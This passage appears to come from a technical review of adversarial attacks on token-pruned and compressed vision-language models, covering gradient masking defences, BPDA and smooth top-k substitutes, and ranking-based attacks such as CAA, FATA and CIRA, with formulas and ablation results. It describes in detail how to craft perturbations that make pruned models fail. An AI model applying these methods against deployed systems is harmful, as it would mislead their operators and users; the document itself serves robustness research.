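Other recent results on quantisation are harder to interpret. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) tested adversarial patches, which visibly alter one area of an image. Against Swin-S, an image classifier, one type of patch succeeded 91.8% of the time at 32 bits and 62.1% at 8 bits. If the patches came from the 32-bit model, quantisation reduced their success rate by about a third, far more than in the experiments on brain signals.

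*Breaking TinyML* (2026) used 50,000 queries to build a copy of an 8-bit device's model, then computed attacks on the copy. It reports that these attacks worked equally well on the device and on full-precision models, but also that they were less effective at full precision. These statements conflict, so the result adds little evidence either way.

### Why a fixed change may preserve an attack better

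A single step of PGD shows how similar gradients preserve an attack. Let g be the full model's gradient for an image and h the compressed model's. The attacker moves every colour value by ε according to the sign of g. To a first approximation, the compressed model's loss then rises by

ε Σᵢ sign(gᵢ) hᵢ = ε (1 − 2w) Σᵢ |hᵢ|,

where w is the share of the total size of h that lies in entries where g and h have opposite signs. An attacker who knew h would achieve ε Σᵢ |hᵢ|, so transfer keeps a fraction 1 − 2w of the best possible step. In EEGNet, the signs agreed on 86% of entries after half the weights were gone. If the other 14% were of average size, the transferred step would keep 72% of its effect. Disagreements are likelier where the gradient is close to zero, which makes w smaller, and this may be part of the reason why the measured efficiency was as high as 96%.

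The same reasoning applies to token pruning only while the selection stays the same. Suppose the compressor chooses the set of tokens m for the clean image x and the set m′ for the attacked image x + δ. The total change in the pruned model's loss is then

L(x + δ, m′) − L(x, m) = [L(x + δ, m) − L(x, m)] + [L(x + δ, m′) − L(x + δ, m)].

The first bracket is the damage with the original selection held fixed, and similar gradients should preserve it. The second is the effect of changing the selection. Weight pruning leaves no selection for an attack to change, so the second bracket is always zero. With token pruning it can be positive or negative, because the newly selected tokens may contain worse or better evidence than those they replace, and a full-model attack has no control over which. The selection also differs between images even without an attack, so the gradients of the full and pruned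 models may match well on some images and poorly on others.

This argument predicts that attacks will transfer less reliably, but not necessarily more weakly on average. The FastV results are compatible with that, since the attack gained strength in some rows and lost it in others. However, these results are averages over many questions, so they can't show how much the effect varies between images.

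Most of the token compressors in these studies leave every weight unchanged, which should also help an attack transfer. Weight pruning, by contrast, alters the network, and the retraining alters it again. When the compressor runs after the encoder, VEAttack's distortion reaches the selection step in full. The corrected ratios on VQA-v2 and TextVQA suggest that this can be enough to preserve the attack's strength even when the model discards two-thirds of its tokens.

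Parekh, Shukla and Shah (2022), in *Attacking Compressed Vision Transformers*, tested attacks on token pruning that adapts to each input, well before the recent work on vision-language models. They used DeiT, an image classifier that divides pictures into tokens, and added a small network that decides which tokens to drop from each picture. They trained three versions, with keep rates of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Universal perturbations from the full model transferred very well to all three, though less well as the model dropped more tokens. They attribute the decline to the greater change in the model's structure.

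Their experiment can't separate the effect of the choice of tokens from that of the change in weights, because they trained the pruned versions. A universal perturbation is also a special case. The attacker does not fit it to any one image's tokens, so it may depend less on which tokens the model keeps than do the perturbations that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues computed for each image.

The studies of fixed compression and of token pruning also measure the loss in attack strength differently. Rehman and Shafique divide the damage from a transferred attack by the damage from the same attack computed on the compressed model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues computed their standard attack only on the full model. Their accuracies therefore measure how much of the attack survives pruning, but not how much stronger it would have been if the pruning step had been included when computing it.

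## Whether the missing gradient is what stops the attack

If attacks on pruned models fail because top-k selection blocks the gradient, an attacker who substitutes another gradient should succeed. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers tested this idea on two proposed defences for image classifiers that discard part of the network's computation. Both defences failed once attackers found a usable gradient.

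### Defences that discarded activations

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, proposed the earlier of the two. Activations are the numbers that one layer of a network passes to the next. The defence draws activations at random, r times per layer and with replacement, and keeps every activation it has drawn at least once. An activation with value hⱼ has the probability pⱼ = |hⱼ| / Σₖ|hₖ| in each draw, so it survives with probability

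qⱼ = 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ.

The defence sets the other activations to zero and divides each one it keeps by qⱼ, which leaves each activation's average value unchanged. If r equals the number of activations in the layer, the defence keeps an activation of average size about 63% of the time and one twice as large about 86% of the time. Dhillon and colleagues added this step to a finished classifier without retraining it. They reported that the random pruning made the classifier more robust. Without it, a one-step attack that changed each colour value by at most 2 on a 0-to-255 scale cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.8% to 56.4%.

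Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, used top-k selection itself. In every layer, they replaced the ReLU with

φ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is among the k largest activations in the layer, and 0 otherwise.

Here the score is also the value, so the kept activations have a usable derivative. Discontinuities are what make the attack difficult. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations win in one layer, which changes the winners in later layers. Xiao and colleagues proved that in a sufficiently wide layer with random weights, even a slight change in the input's direction almost always alters the set of winners. They knew of no smooth approximation to such a network, and expected any approximation's errors to build up from layer to layer.

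Both defences relied on gradient masking, in which a model appears robust because its gradients are missing or misleading, but harmful inputs still exist. The usual test for gradient masking is an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

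The 2018 attack on stochastic activation pruning averaged the gradient over ten random runs at each step and was reported to reduce accuracy to 0% at a bound of about 8/255. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020) corrected a mistake behind that result. The original defence averages its output over many random runs, but Carlini's reimplementation left this out. To keep clean accuracy at about 83%, he had doubled the number of draws, so his version discarded fewer activations. Against the correct version, the 2018 attack produced the attacker's chosen wrong class on fewer than half the images, even after 10,000 steps.

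Dhillon and Carlini then computed the attack on the full network and fed the resulting images to the pruned one. The success rate rose to 70%, higher than with the pruned network's own gradient. Their final attack ran each image forward through the pruned network but computed the gradient as if nothing had been pruned, which reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke the k-winners-take-all defense. When they ran ordinary PGD for 400 steps, the loss jumped up and down and the attack found wrong answers mostly by chance. Near a clean image, the loss stayed nearly constant over a very short distance, jumped, and stayed nearly constant again. They therefore estimated its average slope over a wider area, using 20,000 random perturbations with a standard deviation of 8/255 at each of 100 steps.

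| Defence | Accuracy reported for the defence | Accuracy under the final attack | Source of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic activation pruning | About 83% on clean images | 0.1% | The unprotected network |
| k-winners-take-all | 13.1% under attack | 0% | Average slope around the image |
| k-winners-take-all, trained on attacked images | 50.7% under attack | 0.16% | Average slope around the image |

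Training on attacked images had given the same classifier 43.6% with an ordinary ReLU, so adding k-winners-take-all made it far less robust.

Averaging works because the average of a function with jumps can be smooth. For normally distributed noise z, scaled by η, the slope of the average loss is

∇E[ L(x + ηz) ] = E[ z · L(x + ηz) ] / η.

The right-hand side uses only values of the loss, so it includes the jumps. In the four-token example, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the scores of tokens 2 and 3 (0.60 and 0.50) makes token 3 overtake token 2 in about 24% of draws and lowers the average output from 2 to about 1.4. Lowering token 2's score makes the swap more frequent, so the average output has a slope even though the actual output is flat. Tramèr and colleagues' printed formula averages ordinary gradients, which would miss the jumps, but their text describes a black-box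 attack that compares loss values.

The method needs about two million evaluations per image, which is feasible for a small classifier but would be far too slow for a vision-language model. An attacker targeting token pruning would need a faster substitute.

### A smooth substitute for top-k

The simplest substitute is the straight-through estimator. Suppose a defence g rounds every colour value before the classifier f receives the image. Rounding has no useful derivative, but the rounded image g(x) is close to x. Athalye and colleagues therefore treat the derivative of g as 1:

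∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x).

The forward pass still uses the real rounding, and only the backward pass leaves it out. They call the general method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), and it can use any similar smooth function as the substitute in the backward pass. In their tests, using the substitute in both passes made the attack much weaker or useless against some defences.

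Athalye and colleagues used BPDA against thermometer encoding, which turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, for example, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. In the defence's original evaluation, accuracy was 50% under an attack built for these discrete codes. BPDA replaced each hard step with a ramp in the backward pass and reduced accuracy to 0% at the same perturbation bound. For a version trained on attacked images, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%.

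Treating the derivative as 1 makes less sense for top-k selection, because the mask removes most tokens and so is far from leaving the input unchanged. A better substitute gives each token a weight between 0 and 1:

pᵢ = σ( (sᵢ − t) / τ ), with the threshold t chosen so that Σᵢ pᵢ = k.

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and τ sets how gradual the rise is. As τ shrinks towards zero, the weights approach the hard mask mᵢ. The straight-through version is

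m̃ᵢ = pᵢ + sg( mᵢ − pᵢ ),

where sg means that backpropagation treats the bracket as a constant. The value of m̃ᵢ is exactly mᵢ, so the model prunes as usual, but its derivative is that of pᵢ.

The four tokens in the example have scores of 0.90, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.10. With τ at 0.1, the threshold is about 0.546 and the smooth weights are 0.97, 0.63, 0.39 and 0.01. The table compares the resulting derivatives with those from ordinary backpropagation.

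| Token | Value | Ordinary derivative of the output with respect to the score | Straight-through derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.75 |
| 3 | −3 | 0 | −3.13 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 |

An attacker who wants a lower output now has a reason to lower token 2's score and raise token 3's. One signed step of 0.06 on every score swaps their order, and the output falls from 2 to −0.5. Unlike the gradient through a mixture-of-experts gate, this gradient also depends on the value of the token about to enter the kept set. If token 3's value were 3 instead of −3, the derivative with respect to its score would be positive, and the attacker would keep it out.

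To use the substitute, the attacker has to keep the discarded tokens in the computation with a weight of zero, because a deleted token has no effect to differentiate. At τ = 0.005, the derivatives for tokens 2 and 3 shrink to about 0.01, so in a real model the effect of the pixels on token content would outweigh them. A large τ gives a stronger signal but describes a model that barely prunes. Dhillon and Carlini warn that BPDA uses an incorrect gradient and that attacks often do worse with it unless the attacker applies it carefully.

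### Losses built on the scores

An attacker targeting token pruning has the easier option of building the loss on the token scores. The scores are still smooth functions of the image, so the loss has a usable gradient, and backpropagation does not pass through the selection step. In k-winners-take-all, by contrast, every layer after the first receives activations that have passed through a selection.

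*DeSparsify* (Yehezkel, Zolfi and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to slow down image classifiers that prune their tokens. It searched for images on which the models would discard as few tokens as possible. A second loss term kept the predicted class the same to make the attack harder to notice.

One of their targets, Adaptive Token Sampling, gives each token a score based on the attention it receives from the classification token, and the scores sum to one. Picture the tokens laid end to end along a line from 0 to 1, each taking up a length equal to its score, with evenly spaced markers along the line. A token survives if at least one marker falls on it. With four markers and scores of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, three markers fall on the first token and only two tokens survive. With four equal scores, all four survive. Yehezkel and colleagues therefore minimised the divergence between the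 scores S and a uniform distribution U, averaged over the layers:

L = (1/N) Σₗ KL( Sˡ ‖ U ),

where N is the number of layers. The number of surviving tokens changes in jumps, but this loss is smooth. The attack raised the number of arithmetic operations by 74% and energy use by 72%.

The other two targets needed different losses. A-ViT adds up a halting score for each token across layers and drops the token once the total passes a threshold, so the attack pushed the totals towards zero. AdaViT uses a small network to decide whether to keep or drop each token. Training required a gradient, so AdaViT's designers had already made this decision differentiable with the Gumbel-Softmax, a smooth, randomised approximation of a discrete choice. The attacker could use the same gradient to push every decision towards "keep".

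### Reversing the order of the tokens

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues applied the same principle to wrong answers in their white-box attack from January 2026, the Compression-Aware Attack, or CAA. Although they argue that discrete selection makes gradient-based optimisation ineffective, CAA itself runs PGD. Its central loss compares pairs of tokens:

L_rank = −Σ_ℓ Σ_m log σ( ŝ_ℓ − ŝ_m ).

Here ℓ runs over the tokens that scored lowest on the clean image, m runs over those that scored highest, and ŝ is a token's score on the attacked image. Each pair adds less to the loss as the low-ranked token's score rises relative to the high-ranked token's. Similar terms reverse the order within the low-ranked group, so that its least informative tokens rank highest.

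CAA has two further losses. One aligns the low-ranked tokens with the text vectors used to compute attention, which raises the tokens' scores more directly. The other, called semantic erasure, moves the tokens' content away from its clean value. The attack changes only the patches behind low-ranked tokens, so the full model still receives the important patches unaltered.

At a perturbation bound of 32/255, the full models lost an average of 8.01% of their clean accuracy, while the pruned models, which kept 20% of their visual tokens, lost 56.60%. The loss grew as the pruned models kept fewer tokens. On POPE, LLaVA with FastV lost 36% of its clean accuracy when it kept half the tokens and 78% when it kept a tenth.

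Zhang, Zhang and colleagues removed parts of CAA one at a time to find out which ones mattered. The table gives the share of clean accuracy that the pruned model lost, averaged over LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL on three sets of questions.

| Version of CAA | Relative loss of accuracy after pruning |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.669 |
| Without semantic erasure | 0.581 |
| Without the hierarchical ranking constraint | 0.571 |
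| Raising absolute scores instead of relative order | 0.172 |

They explain the last row by noting that raising a token's score doesn't get it into the top k if the important tokens still score higher. Both versions have a usable gradient, so the large difference between them comes entirely from the choice of loss.

The pairwise form may matter less than this comparison suggests. The derivative of −log σ(d) is −σ(−d), which is close to −1/2 when d is near zero. If the scores are plain attention weights, as the paper's definition implies, most differences between tokens are tiny, so most pairs get nearly the same weight. The loss then behaves much like the total score of the low-ranked tokens minus that of the high-ranked ones, each multiplied by a constant. In that case, the version with absolute scores fails mainly because nothing pushes the important tokens down. For example, low-ranked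 tokens could gain attention at the expense of the text tokens without displacing any important visual tokens. Testing a version that uses the plain difference between the two groups would settle whether the pairwise form matters.

Restricting the change to low-ranked patches helped protect the full model. In one set of experiments, the full model kept 91.5% of its clean accuracy when Zhang, Zhang and colleagues perturbed only those patches, and 76.9% when they perturbed the whole image. T-CAA, the black-box version, also worked on models whose weights and pruning settings the attacker did not know. On average, those models kept 30.0 percentage points less of their clean accuracy with pruning than without it.

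### Attacks that use only the encoder

The two attacks from September 2026 need less access than white-box CAA. Yan and colleagues designed theirs, the Feature-Aware Token Attack or FATA, to use only gradients from the vision encoder. It selects the 64 patches that receive the most attention from the CLS token on the clean image, and keeps this set M fixed throughout. It then minimises

L = Σ sᵢ + λ · ( 1 − mean cos(hᵢ, hᵢᶜ) ),

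where the sum and the mean both run over M. Here sᵢ is the attention that patch i receives on the attacked image, hᵢ is its vector there, and hᵢᶜ is its clean vector. The sum lowers the patches' priority, and the other term preserves their content for the full model. Neither requires a derivative of the ranking, because the attack ranks the tokens only once, before it starts.

Under attack at a bound of 2/255, LLaVA kept 96.3% of its clean accuracy when it used all its tokens. Of the cases that the full model still answered correctly under attack and the pruned model had answered correctly on the clean image, 22.1% failed after pruning. Under CAA at the same bound, LLaVA kept 89.8% of its clean accuracy with all its tokens, and the failure rate after pruning was 15.7%. With modified versions of FATA, the failure rate was 46.4% on Qwen3.5 and 40.4% on InternVL3.5, but those tests used very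 small token budgets, at which pruning alone had already lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy from 89.6% to 65.1%.

| Version of FATA | Full-model accuracy kept | Failures after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Attention suppression only | 66.7% | 32.9% |
| Content preservation only | 98.5% | 14.5% |
| Both | 96.3% | 22.1% |

The 14.5% in the middle row is surprisingly high for a perturbation that only tries to preserve the 64 patches. But PGD starts from random noise, and the preservation loss ignores the other 512 patches. The tests also used the smallest tested budget that kept at least 80% of clean accuracy, where many correct answers were probably fragile. The 14.5% is therefore closer to a background rate than to the effect of a deliberate attack. Suppressing attention adds 7.6 points to it, while CAA adds only 1.2 points at this bound. The much larger effect in the original CAA tests came at a bound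 sixteen times as loose.

FATA lowers absolute scores, which might seem to conflict with the failure of absolute scores in CAA. But FATA pushes important tokens down instead of pushing unimportant ones up. The CLS attention weights also sum to one over the patches and the CLS token itself, so most of the attention that the 64 patches lose has to go to other patches. The push is uneven, however. If S is the total attention on the 64 patches within one attention head, the derivative of S with respect to the value that enters the softmax for patch i is

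sᵢ (1 − S).

It is largest for the patches that already receive the most attention and small for those near the cutoff, where a swap would need the least change.

Li and colleagues avoid this unevenness in the Compression-Induced Risk Attack, or CIRA, by giving every token a target based on its clean rank. The highest-ranked token gets the target 0, the lowest gets 1, and the others are evenly spaced between them. CIRA then maximises the correlation between the attacked scores and these targets:

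L_select = corr( sᵃ, R(sᶜ) ),

where sᵃ and sᶜ are the attacked and clean scores and R converts clean scores into targets. The clean ranks are constants and the attacked scores enter as plain numbers, so the loss is smooth even though its purpose is to reverse a ranking.

In the four-token example, the targets are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the correlation starts at −0.98. Swapping tokens 2 and 3 raises it only to −0.94, although this swap alone changes the pruned answer. CIRA continues towards complete reversal because the attacker doesn't know the token budget and so can't tell which swap will change the answer.

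A second loss protects the content of the tokens that CIRA pushes out of the selection. It weights each token by the fraction of possible budgets k at which the token was in the top k before the attack but no longer is. For a token that falls from rank 10 to rank 101, with budgets between 32 and 192 equally likely, the weight is 69/161, or 43%. The weights depend on ranks, so they have the same useless derivative as top-k selection. Li and colleagues treat them as constants within each PGD step and recompute them at the next.

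CIRA caused compression-specific failures on 20.35% of eligible images, averaged over four compressors, three question sets and four budgets. The full model failed on 6.92% of the images it had answered correctly before the attack. The rate of compression-specific failures rose from 12.04% at 192 tokens to 28.78% at 32. It averaged 16.2% with FastV, even though FastV ranks tokens by attention inside the language model and CIRA never uses that attention. The ranking CIRA attacks must therefore overlap with FastV's enough for the attack to disturb both.

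### The same gradients with a different loss

The comparison of CIRA with VEAttack comes closest to separating the effect of the gradient from that of the loss. Both attacks use gradients from the same encoder, a bound of 4/255 and 100 steps, and neither differentiates through a selection step. The table gives Li and colleagues' results for LLaVA with VisionZip, averaged over the three question sets. The figures for compression-specific failures are also averaged over the four budgets.

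| Attack | Compression-specific failures | Failures of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| CIRA | 18.22% | 6.92% |
| CIRA without the content-preservation loss | 17.04% | 23.10% |
| CIRA without the selection loss | 3.68% | 3.77% |
| VEAttack | 5.10% | 45.95% |
| CAGE | 5.72% | 50.20% |

Removing the selection loss cuts compression-specific failures by four-fifths. This ablation is less informative than it looks, because the remaining loss only protects tokens that have already been displaced. Without the selection loss, nothing deliberately displaces tokens, so the attack is little more than random noise.

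VEAttack is the better comparison because it is a strong attack with a usable gradient. It made the full model fail on almost half the images but produced less than a third as many compression-specific failures as CIRA. Only images that the full model still answers correctly can count as compression-specific failures, and the failure rate among those images is about 9% for VEAttack, 11% for CAGE and 20% for CIRA. This adjustment shrinks CIRA's advantage over VEAttack to about a factor of two, and a missing gradient can't explain that difference.

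### Where the obstacle remains

The missing gradient hinders an attacker who runs ordinary PGD on the pruned model's answer, because backpropagation ignores every possible change in which tokens are selected. But CAA, FATA and CIRA all use PGD successfully because they replace the loss on the answer with a loss on the scores. The claim that discrete selection makes gradient-based optimisation ineffective is therefore too strong for compressors that rank tokens by attention.

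These attacks don't show how much the missing gradient weakens an attack that keeps the loss on the answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compared CAA with an attack computed on the full model, so they changed both the loss and the model. A cleaner experiment would keep the pruned model and its answer loss fixed, and run PGD once with the ordinary gradient and once with a smooth top-k in the backward pass. The history of stochastic activation pruning suggests adding a third run with the full model's gradient, which might be the strongest.

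A loss on the scores also lacks the information a smooth top-k would provide about how each token affects the answer. CIRA and FATA assume that highly ranked tokens are useful evidence and that the rest are poor replacements. In the four-token example, CIRA's first step would lower token 2's score and raise token 3's, just as the straight-through gradient does, but it would do the same if token 3's value were 3. The swap would then raise the pruned output from 2 to 2.5 and make the correct answer more secure. CAA's semantic erasure reduces this risk by damaging the tokens that CAA promotes.

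The approach is also less direct when a compressor has no attention score for the attacker to change. DivPrune chooses a diverse set of tokens, so whether it keeps a token depends on which others it keeps. None of the main experiments on CAA, FATA or CIRA included DivPrune. An attacker could try to build a smooth loss from the distances between tokens, but the success of attacks on attention rankings is no evidence that this would work.

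## Whether the damage comes from the ranking or from the kept tokens

CAA, FATA and CIRA reorder tokens on purpose. Random noise and attacks on the full model are not designed to do this, but they also make pruned models fail. The perturbation may change which tokens the compressor keeps, so the language model never receives the evidence it needs, or it may corrupt the content of tokens that the compressor would have kept anyway. In the earlier formula for the change in the pruned model's loss, the bracket in which the selection changes measures the effect of reordering, and the bracket with the selection held fixed measures the effect of corruption.

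### Noisy images with the clean ranking

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues separated the two effects by giving LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL noisy images while forcing the compressor to use the ranking from the clean ones. They compared three runs:

- the clean image with its own ranking
- the noisy image with its own ranking
- the noisy image with the clean image's ranking

The third run's accuracy was close to the clean run's, even with noise of up to 64/255. If the noise did its damage by corrupting the tokens' content, the third run should have been about as bad as the second. The researchers conclude that this kind of noise mostly preserves what the tokens mean but changes their order.

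Their accuracy figures for noise on POPE already suggested this, since the full models lost much less accuracy than the pruned ones. The clean-ranking run rules out the alternative explanation that the pruned models lost more because a model with fewer tokens is worse at averaging out the noise in each one.

The result doesn't carry over to optimised attacks, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report this test only for random noise. Their standard PGD attack makes even the full model fail on most POPE questions, with no token selection. If the pruned model were forced to use the clean ranking, it would still receive a fifth of the tokens on which the full model had already failed, so this would probably restore little accuracy.

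### How to measure a disturbed ranking

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues used four measures to compare the ranking of a noisy image with that of the clean one. Two of them cover the whole ranking. Kendall's τ takes every pair of tokens and compares the number of pairs in the same order, C, with the number in the opposite order, D:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

Spearman's ρ is the ordinary correlation between the tokens' rank numbers. Both are 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

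The other two measures concern the top of the ranking, where the compressor selects tokens. Top-100 preservation is the share of the clean image's 100 highest-ranked tokens that stay in the top 100 after noise is added. Bottom-100 infiltration is the share of the clean image's 100 lowest-ranked tokens that move into the top 100. As the noise grew, both correlations and top-100 preservation fell on both models, and bottom-100 infiltration rose.

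In the four-token example, swapping tokens 2 and 3 reverses one of the six pairs, so τ is 0.67 and ρ is 0.8. The ranking is fairly stable by these measures, but the pruned model's answer has changed. The top-two versions of the other measures are both 50%, which reflects the damage better.

At a retention rate of 20%, LLaVA keeps 116 of its 576 tokens, so the top 100 is close to the set it uses. A random reordering would give about 17% for both preservation and infiltration. Preservation also falls when a token slips from rank 99 to 105, which may do no harm. Infiltration counts only tokens that have climbed from the last hundred places, so it is better evidence that the model has received poor replacements.

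### Why a full model can recover

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also tracked these measures across the language model's layers under CAA, which attacks the ranking at layer 2. At that layer, many of the bottom 100 tokens entered the top 100. Without pruning, the disturbance was temporary because attention in later layers returned to the informative tokens.

Without pruning, the model can recover because an attention weight only determines how much one token draws from another in a single layer. If an important visual token gets a low weight at layer 2, its vector stays in the sequence, and the text tokens can still draw on it in any of LLaVA's remaining 30 layers, each of which computes new weights. If FastV prunes the token after layer 2, the softmax in those layers divides all the attention among the tokens that are left, so no later layer can correct the mistake.

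If this explanation is right, pruning later should do less harm, because the text tokens can attend to the whole image for more layers. The results for T-CAA, the black-box version of the attack, are consistent with that. On POPE, with a tenth of the tokens kept, the pruned models lost 65% of their clean accuracy when they pruned at layer 2, 68% at layer 4, 58% at layer 6, 47% at layer 8 and 40% at layer 10, averaged over three pairs of surrogate and target models. Another possible reason for the smaller losses is that T-CAA controls the ranking less well in deeper layers, although it was optimised for layers 1 to 11 together.

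When a compressor runs after the encoder, an attack on its ranking harms the full model only if the attack also changes the content of the tokens. VisionZip, for example, ranks tokens by CLS attention, which the language model never receives. Without compression, LLaVA passes all 576 tokens to the language model whatever their ranking, and the language model computes its own attention over them.

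### Distorted tokens at the top of the ranking

Zhang, Liu and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion for VEAttack. They found that the most-attended tokens were also the most distorted, so they call compression a "distortion concentrator" that leaves the model with the most corrupted evidence.

However, they ranked the tokens by their attention on the attacked image rather than the clean one. A heavily distorted token at the top of this ranking may have been important in the clean image too, in which case the attack corrupted evidence that the compressor would have kept anyway. It may also have been a background token that the attack both distorted and moved up the ranking. Their results would look the same in both cases. Repeating the measurement with the clean ranking would show which is more common.

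Their work on detecting attacks shows that CLS attention is spread more evenly across tokens in attacked images. A threshold on the share of attention going to the four most-attended tokens correctly classified 94% of clean and attacked images. A threshold set using VEAttack images still classified 92.5% correctly when tested on another attack. More even attention leaves smaller gaps between scores, which makes tokens easier to reorder, but it doesn't by itself change their order.

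CAGE works mainly by corrupting the kept tokens, judging by the effects of its two losses. One loss distorts the tokens likely to survive pruning, and the other steers the ranking towards distorted tokens. On VQA-v2, with VisionZip keeping 64 tokens, robust accuracy was 53.5% under VEAttack, 45.8% under CAGE with the distortion loss alone and 43.0% with both losses. The distortion loss therefore accounts for 7.7 points of CAGE's 10.5-point advantage over VEAttack. Adding the ranking loss contributed the other 2.8 points, but not all of that gain can come from a changed selection, because the ranking loss also strengthened the attack on the full model, where no tokens are pruned.

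### Exchanging tokens after a failure

Li and colleagues tested the role of selection more directly. Once an attack had succeeded, they changed which tokens the model kept. They ran this test before designing CIRA, using VEAttack at a bound of 4/255 against LLaVA with VisionZip. They checked the model's answers every ten steps and, for each question, stopped the attack at the first compression-specific failure they found.

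They then held the encoder's output fixed and swapped 7.5% of the tokens that VisionZip keeps individually (2 of 27 at the smallest budget and 12 of 162 at the largest) for the same number of omitted ones. After each swap, they recomputed the merged tokens and reran the language model.

To choose the tokens, they scored how much each one supported the correct answer. They multiplied a token's vector by a gate gᵢ, normally equal to 1, and computed

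aᵢ = ∂ log P(correct answer) / ∂gᵢ.

A high score means strengthening the token would make the correct answer more likely. The table gives the percentage of failures that each exchange repaired.

| Tokens brought in | Tokens taken out | 192 kept | 128 kept | 64 kept | 32 kept | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 17.9 | 17.2 | 18.4 | 16.1 | 17.4 |
| Highest support | Random | 31.1 | 33.5 | 34.0 | 34.9 | 33.4 |
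| Random | Lowest support | 34.5 | 31.9 | 25.4 | 20.1 | 28.0 |
| Highest support | Lowest support | 46.4 | 44.4 | 38.5 | 38.6 | 42.0 |

Bringing in useful evidence and removing weak tokens both helped, and their combined effect was nearly the sum of the two. With a budget of 32 tokens, bringing in evidence raised the repair rate by an average of 18.6 points, compared with 3.8 for removing weak tokens. At 192 tokens, removal was slightly more effective, at 15.9 points compared with 12.6. A model with a small budget probably lacks evidence, while one with a larger budget may already have enough but also receive tokens that point to the wrong answer.

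Restored tokens helped more when the attack had distorted them less. Li and colleagues measured this drift as (1 − cos)/2, where cos is the cosine similarity between a token's clean and attacked vectors, and divided the cases into thirds by drift. Restoring evidence tokens raised the repair rate by 20.5 points in the third with the least drift (mean 0.314), compared with 10.3 points in the third with the most (mean 0.452). The pattern did not hold at every budget. At 64 tokens, the low-drift and high-drift groups gained 18.2 and 18.0 points, while the middle group gained only 7.0. Li and colleagues describe this link as an association, not as proof that drift causes the difference in repair.

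VEAttack badly distorted even the tokens that drifted least. Their drift of 0.314 corresponds to a cosine similarity of only 0.37 with the clean tokens, yet they could still help the model answer correctly.

### What a successful exchange proves

The experiment shows that changing which tokens the model receives can change its answer when the attacked image and the token budget are fixed. Li and colleagues are justified in calling this a causal effect in the cases they studied, but three features of the test limit what we can conclude from it about the attack.

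The guided exchange uses the correct answer to search for the token swap most likely to make the model answer correctly. Random exchanges control for the number of tokens swapped but not for this use of the answer. Applying the guided exchange to questions that the compressed model gets wrong without any attack would show how many errors the exchange can repair in general.

The cases also probably lie close to the boundary between right and wrong answers, because each comes from the first check at which the compressed model failed. Replacing 2 of 27 tokens at random repaired about one failure in six, which supports this. A full 100-step attack would distort the tokens further and might leave fewer failures that an exchange could repair. Guided exchanges of up to 15% of the tokens repaired only 53.4% of even these early failures, counting a case as repaired if any tested size worked.

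The most important limit is that a successful exchange doesn't prove that the attack changed the ranking. Suppose VEAttack leaves the order untouched but distorts the highest-ranked tokens most. The full model might still answer correctly by using cleaner tokens further down, while the pruned model receives only the distorted ones. Swapping in some of the cleaner tokens would then repair the answer, even though the compressor had kept the same tokens as before the attack. This would explain equally well why bringing back heavily distorted tokens had a weaker effect. To separate a changed ranking from distortion of the kept tokens, Li and colleagues would have had to bring back the tokens that VisionZip selected on the clean image, whether or not they supported the answer.

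At the same bound, VEAttack made the full model fail far more often than it caused compression-specific failures. Pruning can't have caused the full model's failures, so corrupted content explains most of the damage from this attack.

### Attacking the ranking or the content

Whether failures appear before or after compression also depends on what the attack targets. Yan and colleagues followed 14,316 cases that LLaVA had answered correctly with all its tokens before the attack. Before compression, CAA made 8.8% of them fail and FATA 5.3%, far fewer than CAGE. Another 18.7% under CAA and 23.3% under FATA failed only after compression, although compression alone would have caused some of these failures.

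Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compared CAA with a variant that perturbs only the most important patches, corrupting their content while trying to keep their high rank. Both attacks used a bound of 32/255, and FastV kept 20% of the tokens. The table gives the accuracy lost as a percentage of clean accuracy, first for the pruned model and then for the full one.

| Model and questions | Corrupting important tokens: pruned / full | CAA: pruned / full |
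|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, POPE | 19 / 12 | 59 / 6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, POPE | 74 / 31 | 93 / 8 |
| LLaVA, TextVQA | 30 / 29 | 71 / 17 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, TextVQA | 57 / 31 | 71 / 6 |

CAA did more damage than the variant to the pruned model in every row, and less to the full model. But this comparison understates the damage that corrupting tokens can do, because the variant must also preserve the rank of the tokens it corrupts, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues note that these aims conflict. Their standard attack doesn't have this restriction, and it lowered the pruned LLaVA's accuracy on POPE by 86% of its clean value, compared with 59% for CAA. Reordering the tokens is therefore the better way to make only the pruned model fail, but corrupting their content can do more damage overall.

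An attack on the ranking usually changes the tokens' content as well, so FATA and CIRA each include a loss that preserves content. In CIRA, this loss protects the tokens that the attack pushes down. CIRA moved the highest-ranked eighth of LLaVA's tokens down by roughly 270 to 305 places on average, while the top tenth drifted by only 0.124 on average. The lowest-ranked 40% drifted by 0.261, and many of these tokens moved up into the selection. The pruned model therefore loses fairly intact evidence and gets more heavily distorted tokens instead.

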